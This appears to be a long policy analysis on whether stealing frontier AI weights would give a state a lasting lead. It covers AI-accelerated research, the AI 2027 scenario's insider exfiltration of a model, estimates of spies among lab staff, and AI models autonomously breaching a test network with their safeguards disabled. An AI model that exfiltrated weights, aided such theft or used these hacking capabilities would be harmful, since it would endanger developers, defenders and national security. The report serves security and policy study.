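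On November 30 Apple raised the number of trade secrets it says were stolen to at least 481, including information on product strategy, costs and sales, according to Mekelburg in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Much of the new detail came from documents that the two sides had to exchange before trial. This is a serious risk for any company that steals, because a lawsuit over a few files can give the victim's lawyers access to many more.

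OpenAI denies the accusations and says it doesn't need Apple's secrets, but it has agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. On November 27 it filed its own claims. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* reports that OpenAI accuses an unnamed engineer of sending its device plans to his personal accounts and then returning to Apple. Apple denies using him to get information. No court has yet decided whether either company stole anything.

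### Distillation between American companies

American AI companies have also trained models on each other's answers. On April 30, 2026, Musk testified in a separate case against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's models. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training* reports that he first called it a general practice among AI companies and said it was standard to use other AI models to validate one's own. Validating a model means checking its quality, so that defence doesn't cover training on a competitor's answers.

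Musk had an interest in making distillation sound normal, but his admission that xAI did it is credible because it could embarrass his own company. It doesn't show how much time xAI saved. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 suggests that xAI used far more compute than the Chinese developers, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason companies distil. In the same testimony, Musk ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading developers, so distillation had evidently not put xAI ahead of them.

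Other companies defend the technique. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 others signed a letter calling distillation "a widely used technique", according to Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*. That description covers any training on another model's output, including the output of a company's own models or open-weight ones, so it doesn't settle whether a customer may ignore a provider's ban on training competing models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports a less disputed example, in which the American start-up Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, to make early training data.

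Distillation gives an American company a cheap way to get some of what it might otherwise steal. The worst likely outcome is a closed account or a dispute over the terms of service, while breaking in could lead to a criminal conviction.

### Hiring instead of stealing

Hiring a competitor's researchers is the main lawful way to learn how it builds its models. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, makes almost all noncompete agreements unenforceable and strengthened the ban in 2024, so an engineer can leave one company and immediately join its closest competitor.

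Trade secret law limits what that engineer may bring along. It is illegal to copy files or pass on a specific secret, such as the exact settings for a training run, but people may use their general skill and experience in a new job. In 2020 a California appeals court rejected a claim against Apple on these grounds, reasoning that punishing employees for using their own knowledge would effectively ban them from changing jobs. The federal act doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions the judge sets must be based on evidence of a threatened theft, not just on what the person knows.

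The law doesn't stop a competitor from finding the same method independently or working it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully. It is also hard to enforce against a new employee who advises a colleague not to try an experiment. That advice could save weeks of computing time, and it would be hard to prove that it came from a failed run at a former employer.

Companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024, and Mondaq reports that cases involving AI have risen sharply.

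Researchers can be expensive to hire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reason to make a competitor look desperate, so the figure may not be typical. But even at that price, a researcher would cost less than half of what Uber paid Waymo, and would understand the methods well enough to adapt them and invent new ones.

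Hiring is legal and very effective, so an American company has less to gain from theft. A company that stole a model would also risk its reputation with customers and investors for something it could soon have obtained legally.

A Chinese company would find it harder to hire researchers from American companies, who may not want to move to China. The Chinese government also seems to worry about knowledge leaving the country. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the government has discouraged AI specialists from travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek staff have had to hand in their passports. Theft is also less risky for a Chinese company that sells mainly at home, because it has less to fear from an American court.

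## Could a theft grow into a lead of years once AI does AI research?

A stolen model loses its advantage as the owner develops better ones, but the thief keeps whatever its researchers discovered with the model. If the model helped them find better training methods, they can use those methods long after the model is out of date. A model that speeds up AI research could therefore be worth more to steal than one that only answers questions well or finds software flaws.

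The research multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

A thief that starts seven months behind and uses a stolen model only to serve customers is seven months behind again after seven months. But if AI did nearly all the research, a copy of the best model would also be a copy of the owner's research staff. With equal chips, the thief and the owner would then advance at the same speed, so a thief that took a month to get the model running could stay one month behind indefinitely.

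AI models that do research would also improve their own successors. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose models were as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could design a better one. According to Transformer, research based on interviews with AI researchers put the resulting speedup at between two- and twentyfold. Across that range, a theft could be worth anywhere from a few months to several years.

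### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. They and their co-authors extrapolated trends and ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing it in April 2025. The story helps show how the argument works, but it isn't evidence that events will go that way.

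In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026. A thief with the weights could speed up its own research by nearly as much. By the middle of the year, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so it has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that might also be better protected.

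In the scenario AI 2027, China waits for a stronger model before stealing one. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples its algorithmic progress, and keeps it from the public. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers. The copying takes less than two hours, and OpenBrain notices too late to stop it.

OpenBrain leads DeepCent by six months until the theft. The story's February chapter gives no figure for the lead afterwards, but by August it is two months. OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3 by March, so the stolen model is the best in the world for only about a month after the theft. DeepCent keeps training it, and also has methods its spies stole. By August DeepCent's research multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25.

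Two months is a shorter lead than six, but progress is also much faster by then. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. With a research multiplier of m, overall progress then runs at

0.5 + 0.5 × m

times its normal speed. In the six months before the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3, so its lead represents 7.5 to 12 months of progress at the normal speed. In the two months before August the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, and the lead represents 11 to 26 months. Measured in progress instead of time, China is probably no closer to OpenBrain after the theft than it was before.

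### Spies, security levels and the calendar

Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, explained its security assumptions separately in *Security Forecast* (2025). The paper uses two versions of RAND's five security levels, one for model weights and one for training methods. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the class of attacker that level covers from taking a frontier model's weights within two months. To reach a level for methods, it has to keep that attacker from getting more than one of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's research.

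Dean expects a weights file to be about two terabytes, while his figure for methods is one kilobyte, or a few paragraphs of text. He writes that stealing methods needs roughly a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but by his figures it needs about two billion times less. This strengthens his point that methods are much harder to protect.

Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at the second level of weight security in December 2024 and thought Google might be at the third. He expected the leading American company to reach the third level in 2026, the fourth only after the theft, and the fifth around the end of 2027 with a lot of government help.

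He also assumed that about 0.5 percent of the employees with access to the most important secrets were passing them on, as spies or under coercion. He based this roughly on the number of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. The share peaks at 1 percent in 2026, when about 2,000 employees have access, which would give China around 20 sources inside one company. After the theft, OpenBrain cuts access to 200 people and then to about 100, and the last spy loses access in August 2027.

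Cutting access that far might not be enough. If each of 200 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of being a source, the chance of at least one source is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent

With 100 employees, it is still 63 percent. In the scenario, the government wiretaps employees to find the last spy, which goes far beyond anything an AI company is known to do today.

Dean relied partly on anonymous polls of security professionals, and nobody outside an intelligence agency can check the assumed share of compromised staff. The publicly known cases, such as Linwei Ding's at Google, are too few to confirm or rule out that figure. Other parts of the forecast are easier to check against events.

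| | *AI 2027* | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in mid-2026 | about 6 months | mostly estimated at 4 to 9 months |
| Protection of weights in 2026 | SL3 | reportedly at or just below SL3 |
| Compute to train the leading model | 4 × 10^27 operations | under 10^26 for most of Anthropic's 2026 models |
| Chinese AI research | government starts to merge it in mid-2026 | companies still compete |
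| Theft of a frontier model | February 2027 | none publicly known |

The scenario predicted the lag and security well, and these matter most for the theft. It overestimated compute by a factor of at least 40 for most of Anthropic's models. If developers are improving their models with much smaller training runs, algorithms probably account for more than half of progress, and a high research multiplier would speed up progress more than the scenario assumed.

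*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for its milestones, but its median dates were later. Its authors also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In a discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5 on *tdko's shortform*, an online forum thread, one of the scenario's authors agreed that progress seemed slower than the scenario. By November 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario.

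### What six months with a stolen model would yield

If a thief uses a stolen model for T months and its multiplier is m, the extra algorithmic progress, in months at the normal speed, is

T × (m − 1)

Six months of research with Agent-1, at a multiplier of 1.5, yields three extra months of progress, while six months with Agent-2, at a multiplier of 3, yields twelve. A thief could gain those twelve months even if the owner released a better model the day after the theft.

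These figures are too high, partly because the thief's own models would have helped its research anyway. If the thief is six months behind, its models are about as useful for research as the owner's were six months earlier. In the scenario, that means a multiplier of 1.5 when OpenBrain has Agent-2. Another reason is that better algorithms account for only half of progress.

The thief also has fewer chips, which it needs to run the model and to test the ideas the model produces. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster, partly because experiments take compute. DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of chips, so the table below halves the thief's gain. The columns for multipliers of 10 and 25 assume that the thief's own models have reached a multiplier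 of 3, as OpenBrain's had about six months earlier.

| Extra progress in six months | m = 1.5 | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | 3 months | 12 | 54 | 144 |
| Compared with using the thief's own models | 3 | 9 | 42 | 132 |
| Counting algorithms as half of all progress | 1.5 | 4.5 | 21 | 66 |
| Halved for the shortage of chips | 0.75 | 2.25 | 10.5 | 33 |

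In the last row, stealing Agent-2 is worth three times as much as stealing Agent-1. A thief who can steal only once should therefore wait for Agent-2 unless waiting would cut its chance of success by more than two-thirds. A theft saves years only when the multiplier is well above 10 and the thief keeps using the model for months.

The table leaves out some effects. The gain would be smaller because the thief's own models would improve during those six months, but larger because the thief would use the stolen model to build a better one with a higher multiplier.

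The owner also keeps improving faster than the thief. From March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, with a multiplier of 4. By the formula for overall progress, it would make 15 months' worth of progress in the next six months. A thief running Agent-2 with too few chips, at an effective multiplier of 2, would make nine months' worth, so the gap would still widen by six. If the thief had only its own models, it would make 6.75 months' worth, and the gap would widen by 8.25.

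At these speeds, the thief still falls behind the owner, but more slowly than it would have without the theft. The theft could well put it ahead of other countries that have neither stolen nor built such a model.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The most detailed evidence on the real multiplier comes from Anthropic. The research group METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

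METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so could not explain the change.

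METR's figure measures overall progress, not the research multiplier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. On that estimate, AI would have raised the speed of overall progress from 1 to about 1.7. That requires a research multiplier of 2.4 if algorithms account for half of progress, and just under 2 if they account for three-quarters. The scenario puts OpenBrain's multiplier between 2 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic was about on schedule or slightly ahead in October 2026.

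Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Part of Anthropic's speed-up may therefore have been catching up with its competitors. Benjamin Todd suggested this earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when the Mythos model scored unusually well. He also thought the jump might reflect one unusually large increase in training compute, which would be hard to repeat.

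Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists more of METR's caveats. The benchmark index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

A speed-up can also happen without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI again attributed strong signs of acceleration, on three of four measures, to reasoning models. These findings are a reason to be careful about METR's 80 percent, although METR could see internal data that Epoch AI could not.

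In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported a much bigger effect, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and pointed to its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

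Counting code gives a firmer figure, but it still doesn't measure progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

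Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that the speed-up was still below twofold. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two but called a higher factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

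Anthropic's leaders differ in how strongly they claim that AI is speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said after METR's report that AI was speeding up research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

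By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up of the company's AI research from start to finish, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The report drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work, and people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems.

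The two companies' findings are closer than they appear. DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, which matches the bottom of METR's range. The difference was not statistically significant, so DeepMind could not rule out either a modest speed-up or no speed-up.

By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting AI self-improvement for faster development and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), but he gave no figure. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also put much of the improvement down to bets the company had made six or seven months earlier. The October report is better evidence because it had actual measurements, while he had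 new products to promote. The company's research is also unlikely to have changed completely in six weeks.

A reasonable central estimate of the multiplier is around 2 at Anthropic and lower at Google. At those values, a theft today would add little lasting research progress. If the stolen model had a multiplier of 2.4 and the thief's best existing model had one of 1.5, six months of use would yield a little over one extra month of progress after the table's corrections. The gain would be about four months at the top of METR's range and almost nothing at the bottom. The thief would still benefit temporarily from having a better model, and for a Chinese developer that benefit could be about seven months.

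### What the argument needs in order to hold

A stolen model would be worth a lead of years only if AI sped up research much more than anyone has measured. That could happen soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI that full self-improvement was 3 to 12 months away. They know the systems well, but people who build a technology often expect it to advance faster than it does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead underestimated this year's speed-up, expecting only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

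The thief would also need skilled researchers and enough compute. METR heard that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously, so for now a thief would need good researchers of its own. China has them, and it has enough chips to run a stolen model. But Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their models as ordinary customers do. A thief that couldn't use that much compute would get a smaller research speedup from the same weights.

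The stolen model would also have to be better for research than anything the thief could buy or download. Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at 1.7 times when it documented Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. If the best public models already give most of the speed-up, a thief could get much of the benefit through disguised accounts, at least until the provider closed them.

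For a lead to keep growing, researchers would also have to keep finding better methods. *AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers would run into hard limits after five to ten years. AI researchers progressing 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. The owner's methods would then stop improving and the thief would catch up, perhaps within weeks. After that, whoever had more chips would be ahead, which would favour the United States.

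None of this would put the thief ahead of the owner unless the owner slowed down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using its newest model, and the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. A delay like the six weeks Anthropic took before its next training run would use up about three-quarters of that lead. A theft would therefore make it harder for the leading company to pause when AI research was moving fastest and its staff most wanted to check the results.

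## Would a stolen lead change a state's military or economic power?

A state that copied the best American model would match the United States in what that model can do, but not surpass it. It would also gain an advantage over every country that had neither built such a model nor had permission to use one.

A stolen lead would change a state's military or economic power only if the state could use the model for something important. A better model isn't enough to win a war or make an economy grow, and researchers disagree about how much else is needed.

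### Why a few months might matter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. His company, Anthropic, had made the case at more length in *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper on competition with China. The paper argues that the country with the best models will shape the rules for everyone else. It says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models.

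Anthropic expects that when a model gains a new ability in targeting or in finding software flaws, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025.

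The Firefox example is good evidence that first access to a model can be worth a lot, at least to a defender. The evidence for the claim about weeks is weaker. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, which shows that it wants such tools but not how quickly it can put them to use.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, fears that China could develop advanced artificial general intelligence first, perhaps with the help of spies, and gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". Theft alone couldn't produce a monopoly, because the owner would still have its copy. China would also have to improve the stolen model faster than the Americans improved theirs, with fewer chips.

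For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials and examined how AI could upset deterrence, a country's ability to discourage attacks by threatening heavy losses. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter attackers because they are hard to find. If AI made research into detecting them ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress, at the old pace, by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines goes on its first deployment.

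Pruet and colleagues say that whether a few months matter depends on how military abilities grow as AI improves. If they grow gradually, a country that is behind has time to adapt, but if a small improvement suddenly brings a decisive advantage, a country a few months behind could be in serious danger. They don't claim to know which is right, and they add the possibility of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at others.

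Hacking is also where the value of a month is easiest to measure. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lead of L months multiplies the length of task by

2^(L / 4.7)

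A three-month lead lets a model handle tasks about 1.6 times as long, a seven-month lead 2.8 times, and a 24-month lead 34 times. A factor of 2.8 could make very little difference to an attacker, or it could let them take over a network where they would otherwise have got stuck.

### A hacking test that went from never to always

According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network's designers had built in a route for the attacker. They spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would beat it.

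On December 1, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to take control of the systems in a fictional company's research division. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. UK AISI had seen none of these behaviours in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

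Other tests of the same models show a smaller improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that average success on full attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges using real software and hardware, it rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

The improvement from one model to the next looks like a sudden leap on Zero Energy and roughly a doubling on Irregular's tests. We would expect this if ability grows fairly steadily but an attack counts only when every step works. A thief that stole the newer model could do much more against targets the older one could almost break into, but would gain nothing against targets too hard for both.

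In UK AISI's test, nobody was monitoring or defending the network, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to shield. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

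UK AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, but so could a thief.

### What a secret hacking ability would be worth

A government that secretly had such a model could attack many more networks at once than its skilled hackers could handle. It could make about 570 attempts a year by running them back to back at 15.4 hours each, and it could run many such series in parallel. Chinese state hackers already get into large, well-defended organisations, so the model would mainly add speed and scale.

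The thief's advantage would probably outlast its lead in models. UK AISI thinks that open-weight models could have similar hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If so, the stolen model would no longer be a special tool, but the thief could keep any access it had already gained until somebody noticed. Undetected access to another country's power grid or telephone network might be worth little in peacetime but a great deal in a war.

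Theft also undermines one of the main ways to prevent this. A developer can give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that they can find and fix flaws first. Commey points out that this works only if the defenders finish before an adversary gets an equally good model and before the model becomes public. In his model, the chance that they do is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

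where μ is one divided by the average time defenders need, λ is one divided by the average time the adversary needs, and τ is the length of the head start, all in years.

Suppose defenders need three months on average and get a four-month head start. With Commey's figure of about 1.05 years for a sophisticated adversary, which already allows for some theft, the defenders have about a 65 percent chance of finishing in time. If a quick theft cuts the adversary's average wait to one month, the defenders' chance falls to 25 percent. The three-month and four-month figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the chance of finishing is the same every month, but the example shows how much of a defender's head start a theft could eliminate.

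### Codebreaking

There were also discoveries about encryption in late 2026, and a short lead in that field could turn into years of advantage. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption.

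Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, so few outsiders can judge how serious the weaknesses are. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, did say the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

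Anthropic had published separate weaknesses on November 30, in the newer encryption that organisations are supposed to switch to. Exploiting them requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that, at the sizes in use, the attack would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical.

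A state that could secretly break some of the encryption in use could read messages that their senders believe are private. It might also be able to read old ones. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security specialist, Steve Povolny, as saying that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in order to decrypt it later. If an organisation will switch to safe encryption in M years, and its messages must stay secret for S years, an attacker that learns to break the old encryption in T years can read something it shouldn't whenever

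M + S > T

If an organisation switches in four years and its secrets matter for ten, it is at risk from any attacker that succeeds within the next 14 years.

The US government had told its agencies to move their most important systems to new encryption by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, and the rest by 2035. Britain's deadlines are 2031 and 2035. After finding the weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a hostile state had found the weaknesses first and told nobody, everyone would have kept to the slower schedule. A lead of a few months in AI could then have let that state read encrypted messages for several years.

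Two things make this less alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a state that found one couldn't count on being the only one to know for long. Much of the internet has also already switched to newer protection. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with that protection at 70 percent.

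A thief might do better to steal a finding made with the model than the model itself. The finding needs no chips and saves the thief from having to work out what to ask the model. Like a training method, it may fit in a short document, and it is just as hard to guard.

### Why power may depend on adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks a country's power depends more on how widely a new technology spreads through its economy than on who invents it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he compares past industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals at the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it had more ordinary mechanical engineers and used standardised machine-made parts in more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips a century later but didn't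 overtake the United States, where computers spread further through the economy.

If Ding is right, a stolen model would add little to a country's power, because the country would still have to do the slow work of training people and reorganising companies to use it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point about armed forces. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut", and told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process".

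In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and units that know how to use them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

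Bauschard concedes that a lead could matter if it changed what one side could do to the other. His example is a cyberattack on weapons and infrastructure that the victim could neither detect nor recover from.

Even Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It calls model quality the most important part of the competition, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly behind and China gains ground by using them more.

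### Growing an economy and keeping a secret

The argument about adoption is convincing for economic growth. If AI added 10 percent to a country's output evenly over ten years, a theft that brought the whole process forward by seven months would raise output by about 0.6 percent in each of those years. For a large economy, that would be worth far more than the model cost to train.

A stolen model would bring economic gains sooner only if the lack of a better model is all that holds companies back. If they lack trained staff, usable data or the will to reorganise, it would not speed up those gains. Spying did raise East German productivity, but it took two decades and required factories that could use what the spies delivered.

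A shortage of chips would also limit the economic gain. In the vLLM setup mentioned earlier, 16 newer Nvidia chips serve 56 requests to Kimi K3 at a time. If ten million workers each kept one request running, they would need about 2.9 million of those chips, which is probably more computing power than all of China has. An agency running a thousand tasks at once would need fewer than 300.

| Use of the stolen model | What else the thief needs | What ends the advantage |
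|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | A few hundred chips and a skilled team | Defenders close the holes, or similar models become public |
| Finding weaknesses in encryption | Cryptographers and recorded messages | Targets switch encryption, though old recordings stay readable |
| Designing weapons | Laboratories, factories, trained forces and several years | Other countries develop countermeasures |
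| Raising output across the economy | Millions of chips and changes in most companies | Free models catch up, usually within months |

Ding's examples are whole economies over several decades, so they are weak evidence about a small agency with a secret tool. Such an agency doesn't have to retrain a workforce or persuade managers, and it already knows how to use software flaws and intercepted messages.

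Slow adoption can even help the thief, because organisations are slow to adopt defences too. The US government published its new encryption standards in 2024, but ITPro cites a report that only 27 percent of companies are on track to take the necessary precautions in time. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that institutions adapt slowly, a thief could exploit a known weakness for longer.

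A theft is therefore likely to improve a state's spying and hacking more than its economy. It could help with weapons if AI made military research much faster, as in the submarine example, but the state would still need years to build what its researchers designed. The gain in hacking would be largest against countries without access to the best models, such as the allies that the American order of June 2026 cut off.

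### How the victim's response changes the gain

The United States would probably respond to a theft it discovered, and this could take back much of what the thief had gained. If a theft gains G months, the chance of discovery is q and the response costs the thief's side R months, the average net gain is

G − q × R

A Chinese developer seven months behind would gain about six months once it had set up the stolen model. Moonshot's worst-case forecast is that losing its overseas compute would double the time between its major releases. On that forecast, a severe response to the theft would delay each affected release by six months. If the response delayed only one release, the developer would still gain time on average unless discovery was certain. If it delayed two, the developer would gain time on average only if the chance of discovery was below 50 percent.

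Only new penalties count, however, and the United States has already imposed the rule on overseas compute. A country already under heavy restrictions has less to lose from a theft. China could still lose mostly smuggled chips and the foreign tools and servicing that its chipmakers still get. In May, before the overseas rule, Anthropic cited a study estimating that tighter restrictions on access to American compute would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A proven theft would make further restrictions much easier to justify.

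The gains and losses might also fall on different organizations. An intelligence agency would have the stolen model, while companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose the chips. That could make a government hesitate, or it could lead an agency to take the risk because the companies would bear the loss.

The chance of discovery depends on how the thief uses the model. An agency that used it against a few targets a year could hide the theft for a long time. Thousands of break-ins that looked as if they had been carried out with a model unavailable to the public would reveal it. The uses that would add most to a state's power are therefore often the most likely to bring a response.

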